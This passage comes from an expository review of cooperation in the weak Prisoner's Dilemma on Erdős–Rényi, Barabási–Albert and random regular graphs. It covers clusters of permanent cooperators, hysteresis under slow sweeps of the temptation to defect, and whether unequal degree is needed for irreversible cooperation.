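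The equal-degree example assumes that all of the outsider's neighbours can cooperate at once. If at most two of them ever do, that border is safe too. Unequal degrees can also make a border less safe. A cooperator with three neighbours in the cluster is in more danger next to a defecting hub that earns 30 from 20 cooperating neighbours than next to any defector on the regular graph. Inequality protects a cluster when the well-connected players are inside it and the poorly connected ones are outside.

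The condition also limits the shape a cluster can have. A player with only one neighbour in the cluster is guaranteed only 1, while any defector next to it earns at least b. If the player switches to defection, the next one along the chain may be left with only one neighbour in the cluster and may switch too. Chains and branches that border on defectors therefore tend to disappear, leaving loops, where each member has at least two neighbours in the cluster.

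Short loops are much more common on Barabási–Albert graphs than on Erdős–Rényi graphs. According to estimates that Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues cite, the number of loops of length L is roughly proportional to (ln N)^L on Barabási–Albert graphs and to (⟨k⟩ − 1)^L on Erdős–Rényi graphs. With 4,000 nodes and an average degree of 4, ln N is about 8.3 and ⟨k⟩ − 1 is 3, and only ln N increases if the graph grows while its average degree stays the same.

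### Many clusters or one

The 2007 simulations found different arrangements of permanent players on the two kinds of graph.

| | Erdős–Rényi | Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of permanent cooperators | One at low b, then several | One at every b where any exist |
| Clusters of permanent defectors | Several, which merge into one before b = 2 | Several, until everyone defects |
| Chance that any cooperator cluster exists | Falls below 1 at intermediate b, then jumps to zero at b = 2 | Stays at 1 beyond b = 2, then falls gradually to zero |

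On an Erdős–Rényi graph at low temptation, the single cluster of permanent cooperators contains nearly everyone, but it breaks into pieces as the temptation b rises. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues raised b slowly on graphs of 120,000 nodes and counted about 160 clusters at b ≈ 1.23, the largest with about 15 per cent of the nodes. The share of permanent cooperators who have a fluctuating neighbour also rises suddenly at low temptations, which exposes many more of them to defection. At temptations between 1.4 and 1.6, fewer than 1 per cent of players are permanent cooperators.

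#### Rings on Erdős–Rényi graphs

When the temptation to defect is high, Poncela and colleagues found that the few remaining permanent cooperators on Erdős–Rényi graphs form closed loops. The stability condition shows how these loops can survive and why they fail at b = 2.

Each member of a simple ring has two neighbours in the ring, so it always earns at least 2. Suppose each outsider next to the ring is linked to just one member, and all its other neighbours defect. At b = 1.5, the outsider earns 1.5 when it defects, so the ring member never copies it. The outsider may copy the ring member and start to cooperate, but it then earns only 1. Its defecting neighbours earn at least 1.5 by exploiting it, so they never copy it, but it may copy them and return to defection.

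The ring can therefore last indefinitely inside a layer of fluctuating players, with permanent defectors beyond them. Once b exceeds 2, an outsider earns more than 2 from a single ring member, and the ring is no longer safe. This is why cooperator clusters suddenly disappear at b = 2. The calculation doesn't require unequal degrees, so a ring could in principle survive the same way on a regular graph.

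A group in which every player has three neighbours inside the group could survive up to b = 3 in similar surroundings. The smallest such group is four players all linked to one another. An Erdős–Rényi graph with 4,000 nodes and an average degree of 4 has about 11 triangles on average, but only about 1 in 100,000 such graphs contains four nodes that are all linked. Small groups that could outlast the rings therefore almost never occur.

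#### Hubs on Barabási–Albert graphs

Hubs allow a cluster to survive well beyond b = 2. Suppose b = 2.5 and a cooperating hub has 40 neighbours in the cluster. The hub will not copy any defector with 16 or fewer cooperating neighbours, and only about 2 per cent of nodes on a Barabási–Albert graph have more than 16 neighbours of any kind. The cluster always contains the best-connected players, who join loops that would otherwise be separate.

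The 2008 simulations by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues show which players remain in the cluster as the temptation rises.

| Temptation b | Permanent cooperators on Barabási–Albert graphs |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.7 | At least 90 per cent of players, including many with few neighbours |
| 1.7 to 2 | Down to about 10 per cent, as players with up to about 11 neighbours begin to fluctuate |
| 2 to 2.9 | Mostly players above a certain degree, which rises with b |
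| About 2.9 | Only the largest hubs |

Above 2.9, permanent defectors gradually replace the fluctuating players, at much the same rate for every degree.

Between b = 2 and 2.9, the threshold degree that separates permanent cooperators from fluctuating players rises roughly exponentially with b. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues give a rough argument for this. If cooperators are equally common around players of every degree, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector only if it has more than b times as many neighbours. A small increase in b could therefore make cooperators just above the threshold start switching. The range of degrees affected is proportional to the threshold, so the threshold rises faster as it gets higher.

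Given a threshold of 11 neighbours at b = 2, this argument implies a threshold of about 27 at b = 2.9. Only about 30 nodes in 4,000 have more neighbours than that, which fits the finding that only hubs remain. But cooperators are not equally common everywhere, so the argument explains the general form of the threshold's rise better than its exact rate.

Assenza and colleagues found that cooperation was least common among players of intermediate degree, rather than those with the fewest neighbours. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues had seen the same pattern on Barabási–Albert graphs. Some of the last nodes to join the graph have few neighbours, all of them hubs. Once these nodes have copied cooperating hubs, they have no defecting neighbours to copy, so they stay cooperators for as long as the hubs do.

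#### Does a single cluster explain the higher cooperation?

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues attribute the success of cooperation on Barabási–Albert graphs largely to the single cluster formed by permanent cooperators. Many members of this cluster have no fluctuating neighbours, so they are safe from defection and provide steady payoffs to cooperators on the border. In the simulations, far fewer permanent cooperators had a fluctuating neighbour on Barabási–Albert graphs than on Erdős–Rényi graphs.

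This is a reasonable explanation for the difference between those two graphs, but unequal degrees can help cooperation without a single cluster. The randomly rewired scale-free graphs of Poncela and colleagues, described earlier, sometimes had several clusters but still sustained cooperation at higher temptations than Erdős–Rényi graphs.

Unequal degrees also don't guarantee a single cluster. In the series of graphs from Barabási–Albert to Erdős–Rényi, a second cluster occasionally appeared as soon as the graphs differed from Barabási–Albert, and several clusters became normal closer to the Erdős–Rényi end. Poncela and colleagues suggested in 2007 that this happens because the degree variance of the intermediate graphs stays finite as they grow, unlike that of Barabási–Albert graphs. This difference is known to affect how epidemics spread.

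This explanation is probably incomplete, because the rewired graphs, which came two years later, can have more than one cluster despite having the same degrees as Barabási–Albert graphs. The links between hubs, which rewiring reduces, more likely explain the single cluster.

Even on Barabási–Albert graphs, a few cooperators outside the main cluster may never switch while under observation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found up to 14 of them on their much larger graphs. These cooperators could have switched, but having many neighbours made this extremely unlikely. Their effect on the level of cooperation was negligible.

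### How the starting share affects each group

The level of cooperation depends partly on how many players cooperate at the start, but permanent cooperators account for little of this effect. Poncela and colleagues compared populations that started with 10, 20, 40 and 80 per cent cooperators.

On Erdős–Rényi graphs, the final share of permanent cooperators was the same for all four starting shares of cooperators, at every temptation. Total cooperation still differed at high temptations because, when more players cooperated at the start, more players ended up fluctuating and fewer became permanent defectors.

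The similar final shares suggest that most clusters form after the start, when enough fluctuating players in a suitable place happen to cooperate at the same time. If clusters had to be in place from the start, the starting share would matter much more, because a particular ring of six players has a 1 in a million chance of consisting entirely of cooperators when 10 per cent of the population cooperates, and about a 26 per cent chance when 80 per cent does. Once the stability condition holds for every player in a cluster, none can switch back. The graph determines how many players can become permanent cooperators, and the starting share mainly affects how the rest behave.

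The evidence for this is weaker at high temptations, because so few players cooperate permanently that even a large relative difference would be hard to see. For temptations between 1.4 and 1.6, the number of cooperator clusters did vary with the starting share.

On Barabási–Albert graphs, the starting share of cooperators had a moderate effect on the number of permanent cooperators below b = 1.7 and almost none above it. At low temptations, players of any degree can become permanent cooperators, so chance has more influence on which ones do. At higher temptations, permanent cooperation depends mostly on degree, which the starting share doesn't change. The permanent cooperators always formed a single cluster that included the best-connected players.

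As on Erdős–Rényi graphs, starting with fewer cooperators led to more permanent defectors and fewer fluctuating players. The permanent defectors formed about the same number of separate clusters whatever the starting share of cooperators, even though the number of these defectors changed. Poncela and colleagues found no plausible explanation for this.

All these populations started with cooperators in random positions, so the results don't show what happens when a population starts with clusters that formed under a different temptation to defect.

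## Raising and lowering the temptation: what the three graphs do

Most studies of cooperation on graphs fix the temptation to defect, b, and start each run with cooperators in random positions. Outside a simulation, incentives change while people are already cooperating or defecting. To reproduce this, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues changed b in small steps without resetting the players' strategies. They wanted to know whether the level of cooperation at each value of b would be the same when b was rising as when it was falling.

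Earlier results gave some reason to expect cooperation to follow the same path whether temptation was raised or lowered. Poncela and colleagues found that the starting share of cooperators made little difference on Erdős–Rényi graphs except at high temptations. But many different arrangements of permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and fluctuating players can produce the same overall level of cooperation, and an arrangement that formed at one temptation could affect what happens at the next.

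### What hysteresis looks like

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on when a room cools to 18 degrees and off when it warms to 22. At 20 degrees, the heating is on if the room was last at 18 and off if it was last at 22.

Hysteresis in cooperation would show up on a chart with b on the horizontal axis and the share of cooperators on the vertical axis. The line starts near the top left, where b is low and nearly everyone cooperates. As b rises, the line stays high for a while and then drops towards the bottom right. If b then falls and there is no hysteresis, the line retraces its path. With hysteresis, it stays low past the point where it dropped and climbs again only at a lower b, so the two paths enclose a loop. Inside the loop, the share of cooperators at a given b depends on whether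 b has been rising or falling. It might be 80 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second.

A loop can also appear because b changes too fast. If a population needs 50,000 rounds to adjust to each step in b but gets only 5,000, cooperation lags behind both when b rises and when it falls. This kind of loop shrinks as the wait between steps grows, while hysteresis in the stricter sense remains however slowly b changes.

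### The slow sweep

The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a value of b at which about half the players cooperate, and wait for the level to settle.
2. Lower b in small steps until nearly everyone cooperates, letting the population settle and recording the level of cooperation at each step.
3. Raise b in the same way until nearly everyone defects.
4. Lower b again to complete the cycle.

(The paper's text says that the second step ends near full defection, but lowering the temptation raises cooperation, as its figures show.)

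The sweep changes direction at two values of b, the turning points. It has to reverse before the population reaches either absorbing state, full cooperation or full defection, but it can go closer to them on large graphs. At 0.2 per cent cooperation, a population of 120,000 still has 240 cooperators, while the 4,000 players of several earlier studies would include only eight, who could soon disappear by chance.

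Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues don't state the average degree of their graphs, the size of the steps in b or how long they waited at each step. They describe their graphs as 30 times larger than those of Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues and mention no other difference, which suggests that the average degree was again 4.

An average degree of 4 is hard to reconcile with the results for Erdős–Rényi graphs. At that average, about 1.8 per cent of the nodes, or 2,200 out of 120,000, have no neighbours and so never change strategy. If half of them started as cooperators, cooperation could never fall below 0.9 per cent or rise above 99.1 per cent. Yet in the sweeps it came within about 0.2 percentage points of both 0 and 100 per cent. The simulations may have left out the unconnected nodes or used a higher average degree. An average degree of 6, for example, would leave only about 300 nodes without neighbours,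 few enough to fit the results. This uncertainty matters because the temptations at which cooperation falls and recovers probably depend on the average degree.

### Random regular graphs

On random regular graphs, cooperation always followed the same path in both directions. The paper reports this in one sentence and doesn't show the curves or give the degree, the number of graphs or the turning points. *Dynamics and Collective Phenomena of Social Systems* (Gracia Lázaro, 2012), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the study, also says only that the cycles are identical.

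The most serious omission is that the paper doesn't report where the sweeps on regular graphs turned back. On the other two kinds of graph, the return path depended on how close the sweep came to full cooperation or full defection, so readers can't judge whether the sweeps on regular graphs went far enough to reveal a difference. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues write that the result "seems to imply" that irreversible behaviour requires some degree variance, but such a general claim needs more evidence than these runs provide.

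### Two gaps on Erdős–Rényi graphs

There is much more evidence for Erdős–Rényi graphs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 1,000 of them, each with 120,000 nodes. Cooperation followed the same path as temptation rose and fell when the sweep reversed well short of full cooperation and full defection. The paths differed on every graph when the sweep came within about 0.2 per cent of those extremes.

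The researchers call the level of cooperation at which this change occurs a tipping point. There is one near each extreme, and both are about equally far from their extremes. If the sweep reverses before cooperation reaches a tipping point, cooperation retraces its path, but if the sweep reverses later, cooperation returns by a different path.

Gracia Lázaro suggests that such a limit could be relevant to degraded habitats and desperate economic situations. In the model, however, lost cooperation does recover on Erdős–Rényi graphs, but only after b has fallen further than it would otherwise need to.

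The two paths differ at low and high temptations but coincide in between, so they form two separate gaps instead of a single loop.

| Temptation b | While b rises | While b falls |
|---|---|---|
| From about 1 to 1.23 | Cooperation stays high until about 1.16, then drops quickly | Cooperation is lower |
| From 1.23 to 1.5 | Nearly the same level | Nearly the same level |
| From 1.5 to about 2 | Cooperation declines towards zero | Cooperation is lower and hardly recovers until about 1.6 |

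In both gaps, cooperation was higher while b was rising than while it was falling. The level also varied much more from graph to graph while b was falling, which would make sense if recovery depends on where the last few cooperators happen to be.

Because the paths separate again below 1.23, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues conclude that the population's past still matters in the middle range, even though the two levels of cooperation are almost equal there. But the same two gaps could appear even if the population's state in the middle range did not depend on its past. As b fell, the population would then always move from there to the lower path. As b rose, it would follow the upper path only because it had started from nearly full cooperation.

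One way to test this would be to start near full cooperation, raise b to 1.3 and then lower it again. If cooperation went back along the upper path, the arrangement of strategies at b = 1.3 must still have depended on the starting state. If it followed the lower path, that dependence would have disappeared by then.

### How clusters break up and grow back

To explain the two gaps, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues counted the clusters of permanent cooperators in 50 simulations on Erdős–Rényi graphs and measured the size of the largest one. They did this at each temptation value, both when raising the temptation and when lowering it.

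When cooperation is nearly full and b starts to rise, almost all players belong to one giant cluster. It resists defection until b reaches about 1.16, then breaks up quickly. By b ≈ 1.23 it has split into about 160 clusters, the largest with 15 per cent of the players. As b rises further, the clusters shrink and disappear. By b ≈ 1.8, usually only one very small cluster is left.

#### Why nearly full cooperation resists defection

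The same temptation can damage cooperation when defectors are common but be harmless when nearly everyone cooperates. Suppose b = 1.2 and a player with four neighbours has just copied the only one that defects. The other three cooperate, so the new defector earns 3 × 1.2 = 3.6. If one of those three has five neighbours, all cooperators except the new defector, that cooperator earns 4. It will not copy the defector, and the defector may copy it instead.

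Suppose a second neighbour of this cooperator defects. The cooperator then earns only 3, so it may become a defector too. Cooperation was safe in the first case, even though the graph and the temptation were the same.

The extra neighbour protects the cooperator only at low temptations. When just one of its neighbours defects, the five-neighbour cooperator is safe until b reaches 4/3. A cooperator with seven neighbours, facing a defector with six, is safe until b reaches 6/5. On a random regular graph, no cooperator has an extra neighbour, so whenever b is above 1, a newly converted defector in an otherwise cooperative area earns more than the cooperators next to it.

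The calculation suggests why the population can settle at two different levels of cooperation at the same low temptation. It doesn't predict the value of 1.16 at which the giant cluster begins to break up. That value must depend on how players of different degrees are connected.

#### Why recovery starts late

The tipping point near full defection is usually at b = 2 or slightly above. As the previous section showed, this is also where rings of cooperators stop being stable. When b falls again after passing this point, cooperation can regrow only from a tiny cluster.

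Such a cluster grows when fluctuating players around it happen to cooperate at the same time and become permanent cooperators. This rarely happens when few cooperators are left. The number of clusters and the size of the largest increase little until b falls to about 1.6. Then the surviving cluster expands while new ones form separately among the fluctuating players. By b ≈ 1.5, the number of clusters, the size of the largest and the level of cooperation are all close to their values at the same b when b was being raised.

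As b falls below about 1.23, the separate clusters begin to join the largest one. This happens more slowly than the break-up did when b was rising, so cooperation stays lower than it was at the same temptation on the way up.

Earlier simulations at fixed temptations also hinted at a gap near b = 2. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that the chance of any cooperator cluster existing on an Erdős–Rényi graph drops suddenly to zero there. They compared this to a first-order phase transition, an abrupt change of state such as water freezing. Such transitions often show hysteresis. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below its freezing point because ice crystals need somewhere to start. Cooperation is similarly hard to restart after near-total defection, since a new cluster can form only where several neighbouring players cooperate at once.

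On Barabási–Albert graphs, the same chance falls to zero gradually, as in a second-order transition, which normally has no hysteresis. This matches the slow sweeps, where the rising and falling paths on those graphs are almost identical at the highest temptations. The comparison is only suggestive, because the fixed-temptation simulations used much smaller graphs and random starting positions.

### Barabási–Albert graphs

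Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated 5,000 Barabási–Albert graphs of 120,000 nodes, with turning points at 0.1 and 99.9 per cent cooperation. Most graphs showed almost no difference between the paths for rising and falling temptation, but about 250 (5 per cent) showed strong hysteresis.

| | Erdős–Rényi | Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs simulated | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Closest approach to full cooperation and full defection | About 0.2 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
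| Graphs with hysteresis | All | About 5 per cent |
| Where the paths differ | At low and high b, but not in between | From b ≈ 3 down to below 1 |
| Variation between graphs | Larger while b falls | Small while b rises, very large while b falls |

The last two rows describe only the Barabási–Albert graphs that showed hysteresis, except for the small variation while b rises, which applies to all the Barabási–Albert graphs. The paper's main chart for these graphs also averages 100 graphs that showed hysteresis, so it doesn't show how a typical Barabási–Albert graph behaves.

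Repeated sweeps in the same direction on the same graph gave roughly the same curve, so the differences between graphs come mainly from their wiring rather than from chance events during a sweep. This is plausible because the largest hubs in two Barabási–Albert graphs of the same size can have very different numbers of neighbours.

#### Do hubs prevent hysteresis?

Gracia Lázaro at first attributed the low figure of 5 per cent to the shape of the cooperator cluster. On a Barabási–Albert graph, permanent cooperators gather around cooperating hubs, and the thesis concludes that this prevents hysteresis on most of these graphs. Erdős–Rényi graphs have many separate clusters, and on them hysteresis always appears once the sweep passes the tipping points.

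The 2013 paper gives a different explanation, which is that most sweeps turned back too early. If the tipping points on Barabási–Albert graphs are closer to full cooperation and full defection than on Erdős–Rényi graphs, a sweep that turns back at 0.1 per cent may not reach them. The researchers report that larger graphs showed hysteresis more often, and attribute this to larger graphs being able to get closer to the extremes without reaching an absorbing state. They don't give the proportions showing hysteresis for other sizes.

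To test this explanation, they changed the model so that neither strategy could die out. A player could switch to defection only if the number of cooperators was above a fixed minimum, and to cooperation only if the number of defectors was above the same minimum. This minimum is 20 players in the text but 10 in a figure caption. Either value let the sweep go much closer to full cooperation or full defection than before, when it had turned back with 120 cooperators or 120 defectors left.

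All 100 Barabási–Albert graphs in this test showed strong hysteresis, whereas only about five would be expected to if 5 per cent of graphs were capable of it. This is strong evidence that hubs do not prevent hysteresis altogether, but they may make it harder to reach. Every Erdős–Rényi graph showed hysteresis when the sweep came within 0.2 per cent of the extremes, while most Barabási–Albert graphs did not show it even at 0.1 per cent.

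However, the test both moved the turning points closer to the extremes and protected the last few cooperators and defectors from copying that would have eliminated them. At high temptations, this protection could keep cooperators alive in places where they would normally die out, so recovery would start from an unusual arrangement. Applying the same minimum while turning back at 0.1 per cent would show whether the protection makes any difference. Hysteresis increased on larger graphs without this protection, which suggests that the distance from the extremes is at least part of the explanation.

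#### When b has to fall below 1

On the Barabási–Albert graphs with hysteresis, b had to fall below 1 before cooperation reached 99.9 per cent. (The paper prints 0.1 per cent here, but the context requires 99.9.) With b below 1, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player earns more from a cooperating neighbour by cooperating than by defecting. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising.

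The copying rule may explain this. Suppose b = 0.9 and a defecting hub has 20 neighbours, 12 of whom cooperate. The hub earns 10.8 and would earn 12 by cooperating. But players don't work out what they could earn with the other strategy; they only copy neighbours who earn more, and a neighbour with two or three links earns far less than 10.8. The hub will therefore keep defecting unless it compares itself with another hub that earns more, or its own income falls sharply. In the meantime, its low-degree neighbours may copy it.

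A few such hubs could keep cooperation below the turning point of 99.9 per cent, which allows only 120 defectors among 120,000 players. If a single defecting hub has 300 neighbours and half of them defect at any given time, there are already 151 defectors. Whether a graph needs b below 1 to reach the turning point could therefore depend on its largest hubs. This would also help explain why the falling paths vary so much between graphs.

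When b is below 1, the copying rule can also give a probability above 1. Its denominator is large enough only if nobody can earn more than a defector surrounded by cooperators, and in this range a cooperator can. The paper doesn't specify whether its simulations treated these cases as certain copying or used a different denominator. The choice would affect how fast cooperation recovers in this range, though probably not who can copy whom.

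### Why fluctuating players lag first

Erdős–Rényi graphs have many cooperator clusters that can break up and rejoin, but Barabási–Albert graphs have only one important cluster. The few lasting cooperators outside it hardly affect the level of cooperation, although Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues don't rule out that these cooperators influence how the main cluster grows back on some graphs.

As the temptation b falls from its highest value, the main cluster on the graphs with hysteresis is about the same size as it was at the same b on the way up, until b ≈ 2.5. But from b ≈ 3, the total level of cooperation is already clearly lower than it was on the way up. Permanent cooperators make up the same share of the population in both directions, so the difference must come from the fluctuating players.

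For example, suppose 5 per cent of players always cooperate and another 60 per cent fluctuate, cooperating 30 per cent of the time. Total cooperation is then 5 + 60 × 0.3 = 23 per cent. If only 30 per cent fluctuate and the other 65 per cent always defect, total cooperation is 14 per cent, although the cluster of players who always cooperate is the same size. Total cooperation would also fall if the same number of players fluctuated but cooperated less often. The paper doesn't measure these two effects separately.

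The number of fluctuating players probably matters, since Poncela and colleagues found fewer of them on Barabási–Albert graphs that started with fewer cooperators. A population returning from near-total defection also starts with few cooperators.

From b ≈ 2.5 until b falls below 1, the cluster is also smaller than it was at the same b on the way up. The cluster grows when fluctuating players on its border cooperate often enough to become permanent members, so it grows more slowly when players around it cooperate less.

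On Erdős–Rényi graphs, by contrast, the size of the largest cluster lags behind as soon as the temptation starts to fall. But the two graphs may differ less at high temptations than they appear to on the charts. When almost nobody cooperates, the rising and falling paths on a Barabási–Albert graph could differ by a factor of three, say 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, and still look identical on a chart that runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

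### Lasting hysteresis or slow recovery?

The paper doesn't give the waiting time at each step, so some of the lag could come from changing b too quickly. This is most likely after near-total defection, when recovery may depend on rare events.

Rings of cooperators show how rare these events could be. An Erdős–Rényi graph with an average degree of 4 contains about 340 rings of six players, whatever its size. If each player independently cooperates 30 per cent of the time, a ring in which all six cooperate will appear about once every four rounds. At 3 per cent, one will appear about once every 4 million rounds.

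Shorter rings would fill up sooner, but they are less common. Real players also don't switch independently. Cooperators tend to be near other cooperators, so the true waiting times could be much shorter. Even so, a tenfold drop in cooperation could turn a frequent event into one that never occurs in a simulation.

A standard check might not detect this problem. In their 2007 study, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues treated a population as settled once the level of cooperation showed almost no trend over 1,000 rounds. A population that stays at 0.2 per cent cooperation until a new cluster forms would pass that test, even if cooperation were certain to recover eventually.

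The shorter sweeps are the best evidence that the pace was generally slow enough. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, cooperation returned through the same levels when the turning points were well away from the extremes. If those sweeps used the same steps and waiting times, the population had enough time to adjust over most of the range. But recovery from 240 cooperators could still take far longer than recovery from 20,000.

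The repeated sweeps on individual Barabási–Albert graphs don't show whether slow recovery causes the hysteresis. They gave similar curves each time, but slow recovery would also produce similar curves if the waiting time never changed. A more direct test would be to repeat the sweeps on the same graphs with waiting times ten and a hundred times longer. If the gaps between the two paths narrowed steadily, slow recovery would explain at least part of the hysteresis. If the gaps stayed the same size, the sweep's pace would not be the cause.

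## Is unequal degree necessary for irreversible cooperation?

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no hysteresis on random regular graphs, so they cautiously suggested that hysteresis requires some degree variance. They didn't specify whether this applies only to their own model, the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with the discrete replicator rule, or also to every rule under which players imitate successful neighbours, or to every game in which players either cooperate or defect.

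Unequal degree is not necessary for irreversible cooperation in general, because lasting hysteresis also occurs in populations with equal degrees. Such populations are easy to find among cooperation games, and a short calculation produces one for a different imitation rule. It is still plausible that unequal degree is necessary in the 2013 model, though regular graphs may be reversible there mainly because they sustain so little cooperation.

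### Games that need no graph

In the Stag Hunt, hysteresis appears even when everyone meets everyone. All players then have the same degree, so the degree variance is zero.

Suppose R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, and 99 per cent of a very large population cooperates at T = 0.5. Under the replicator equation, cooperation grows if the share of cooperators is above 0.2/(1.2 − T), which is 29 per cent here. As T rises, cooperation stays close to 100 per cent until T is almost 1. Above 1 the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation collapses.

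Suppose T starts to fall again when 1 per cent of players still cooperate. Cooperation doesn't recover at T = 0.5, where recovery needs 29 per cent of players to be cooperating, or even at T = 0, where it needs 17 per cent. Waiting longer at each step only brings the population closer to full defection.

Graphs with equal degrees can also have two stable outcomes under some rules that don't involve imitation. In *Tuning Cooperative Behavior in Games with Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2021), players form opinions about their strategies. Mutual defection is always stable, and mutual cooperation also becomes stable once one parameter of the rule is large enough. On regular graphs, that threshold depends on how many neighbours each player has.

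Wang, Lü and colleagues (2008), in *Phase transition and hysteresis loop in structured games with global updating*, used a rule under which the poorest player switches strategy. On square lattices, where all degrees are equal, the outcome depended on the starting share of cooperators. But they showed hysteresis loops only for scale-free and small-world graphs, so their lattice results are weaker evidence of irreversibility.

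*Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (2026) describes a game whose payoffs change with the players' behaviour. On a complete graph, where everyone meets everyone, full cooperation and full defection can both be stable. On sparser networks, including random regular graphs of degree 4 and 10, the network structure can remove this bistability.

Unlike all these games, the weak Prisoner's Dilemma has only one stable outcome, full defection, when everyone meets everyone and b is above 1. Any lasting hysteresis in this game must therefore come from the graph and the copying rule.

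### Frozen stars under unconditional imitation

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, simulated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma under unconditional imitation on a random regular graph of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each. Half of the players cooperated at the start. Segovia-Martin ran 1,000 simulations of about 100 rounds for each temptation value.

| Temptation b | Average final share of cooperators |
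|---|---|
| 1 to 1.10 | About 92 per cent |
| 1.15 | 64 per cent |
| 1.45 | 19 per cent |
| 1.50 | 7 per cent |
| 1.55 to 1.95 | A few tenths of a per cent at most |

At high temptations, nearly all the surviving groups were stars. The simplest has a central cooperator, who earns 8, and eight cooperating neighbours, who earn only 1 each. These neighbours don't copy an adjacent defector who earns b, because the central cooperator earns more.

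The star can't grow either, because a defector next to an outer player earns b from that player, who earns 1, and so has no reason to copy it. Segovia-Martin also found double stars, in which two linked centres share fourteen outer players. They freeze in the same way.

Segovia-Martin always started from random positions and didn't sweep b, but we can work out what a sweep would do. If a population has only isolated stars left at b = 1.8 and b is then lowered slowly to 1.05, the outer players still earn 1 and the defectors next to them earn 1.05. Nobody copies the outer players, so the stars stay as they are.

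By contrast, when a population reaches b = 1.05 from nearly full cooperation, nearly everyone keeps cooperating. If there is a single defector, it earns 8 × 1.05 = 8.4, and all eight neighbours copy it. Each of these new defectors then has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 7.35. The cooperators next to them earn only 7, but they also have cooperating neighbours who earn 8, so they keep cooperating and defection stops spreading after one step.

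The level of cooperation at b = 1.05 therefore depends on the population's history, even though all degrees are equal. Unconditional imitation is deterministic here, so neither state would change with more time. The stars would start to grow only if b fell below 1.

The cooperative state is protected until 7b exceeds 8, at b = 8/7 or about 1.14. This matches the first sharp drop in the simulations, between b = 1.10 and 1.15. The calculation leaves out rarer groups of other shapes, some of which could begin to grow as b falls. It also doesn't show that stars would remain if b were raised from full cooperation, because defection might eliminate every cooperator first.

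### Outcomes that depend on the start

Durán and Mulet also found that the starting arrangement can matter on equal-degree graphs. In their simulations of unconditional imitation on random regular graphs, the final share of cooperators depended on the initial share when each player had fewer than five neighbours. With five or more neighbours, initial shares between 20 and 90 per cent led to almost the same final share.

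This is consistent with the frozen stars. A random start with 20 per cent cooperators contains many small groups of cooperators in different surroundings, and some of these groups can grow. After a long period of high temptation, only groups that have already stopped growing remain.

*The topological issues of cooperation* (Kuperman and Risau-Gusman, 2011) compares populations that start with 10 and 50 per cent cooperators. The networks have 1,000 to 10,000 players, and within each network every player has the same number of neighbours, between four and eight. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with S = 1 − T, which is harsher than the weak version.

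Cooperation always survived when half the players cooperated at the start. When only 10 per cent did, some populations lost every cooperator, while others ended with many. The starting share also had a strong effect under a second imitation rule that involved chance.

Some of this dependence may come from the small size of the populations. On lattices with six or eight neighbours, a square of four cooperators can take over when the temptation to defect is low, if no other cooperators interfere. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman estimate that a random starting population contains such a square with probability 1 − (1 − p⁴)^N, where p is the starting share of cooperators and N is the population size.

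For p = 0.1, this is about 10 per cent with 1,000 players, 63 per cent with 10,000, and almost 100 per cent with 100,000. In a large enough population, a random start would nearly always contain a group that could spread. Two outcomes from random starts are therefore weaker evidence of hysteresis than two outcomes from different histories of b.

### A sweep on a regular random network

Li, Xu and Hui (2018) give the closest published counterexample in *An effective intervention algorithm for promoting cooperation in the prisoner’s dilemma game*. They lowered and raised the reward R on a regular random network, starting each step from the state the previous step had reached. The share of cooperators showed hysteresis.

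If S and P are both zero, changing R is equivalent to changing b, because multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't affect who earns more and only the ratio T/R matters. For example, with T fixed at 1.2, lowering R from 1 to 0.8 is equivalent to raising b from 1.2 to 1.5. If S or P isn't zero, varying R and varying b are different experiments.

Li, Xu and Hui also found that populations with the same payoffs and the same starting share of cooperators could settle at different levels of cooperation. Cooperators formed ring-like structures in states with little cooperation and compact clusters in states with much more.

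Turning selected defectors at the edge of an existing cluster into cooperators could move a population to a high level of cooperation. The payoffs and the graph therefore allowed high cooperation, but the arrangement of cooperators and defectors kept the population from reaching it without intervention.

This result is strong evidence that a Prisoner's Dilemma can show hysteresis without unequal degrees. It would directly contradict the reversible sweeps of 2013 only if the players used the discrete replicator rule and equivalent payoffs. As the frozen stars show, a different imitation rule could produce hysteresis on a regular graph without affecting that earlier finding.

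*Hysteresis behavior and nonequilibrium phase transition in a one-dimensional evolutionary game model* (Hua, 2013) reports hysteresis in an even simpler setting. The population jumps from defection to cooperation when b is small, but passes gradually through a mixture of the two when b is larger. If the players form a simple chain, everyone has the same number of neighbours except any players at the ends.

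### When cooperation dies out gradually

An abrupt change in cooperation often comes with hysteresis. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) reports a hysteresis loop in a public goods game with punishment when the return on contributions slowly rises and then falls. If cooperation instead declines gradually to zero and has only one settled level at each value of the temptation to defect, there is no hysteresis because cooperation has no second level to stay at.

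On random regular graphs, cooperation disappears gradually under the Fermi rule. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, used a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1 + r and S = −r, and gave each player four neighbours.

| Population | How cooperation disappears as r rises |
|---|---|
| Everyone meets everyone | It jumps from 100 per cent to zero at r = 0 |
| Square lattice | It falls continuously, and ever more steeply near the end |
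| Random regular graph | It falls to zero in a nearly straight line |

Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, found the same straight-line decline with the payoffs of the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. They used random regular graphs of degree 4 with between 40,000 and 4 million players. The level of cooperation didn't depend on the initial state.

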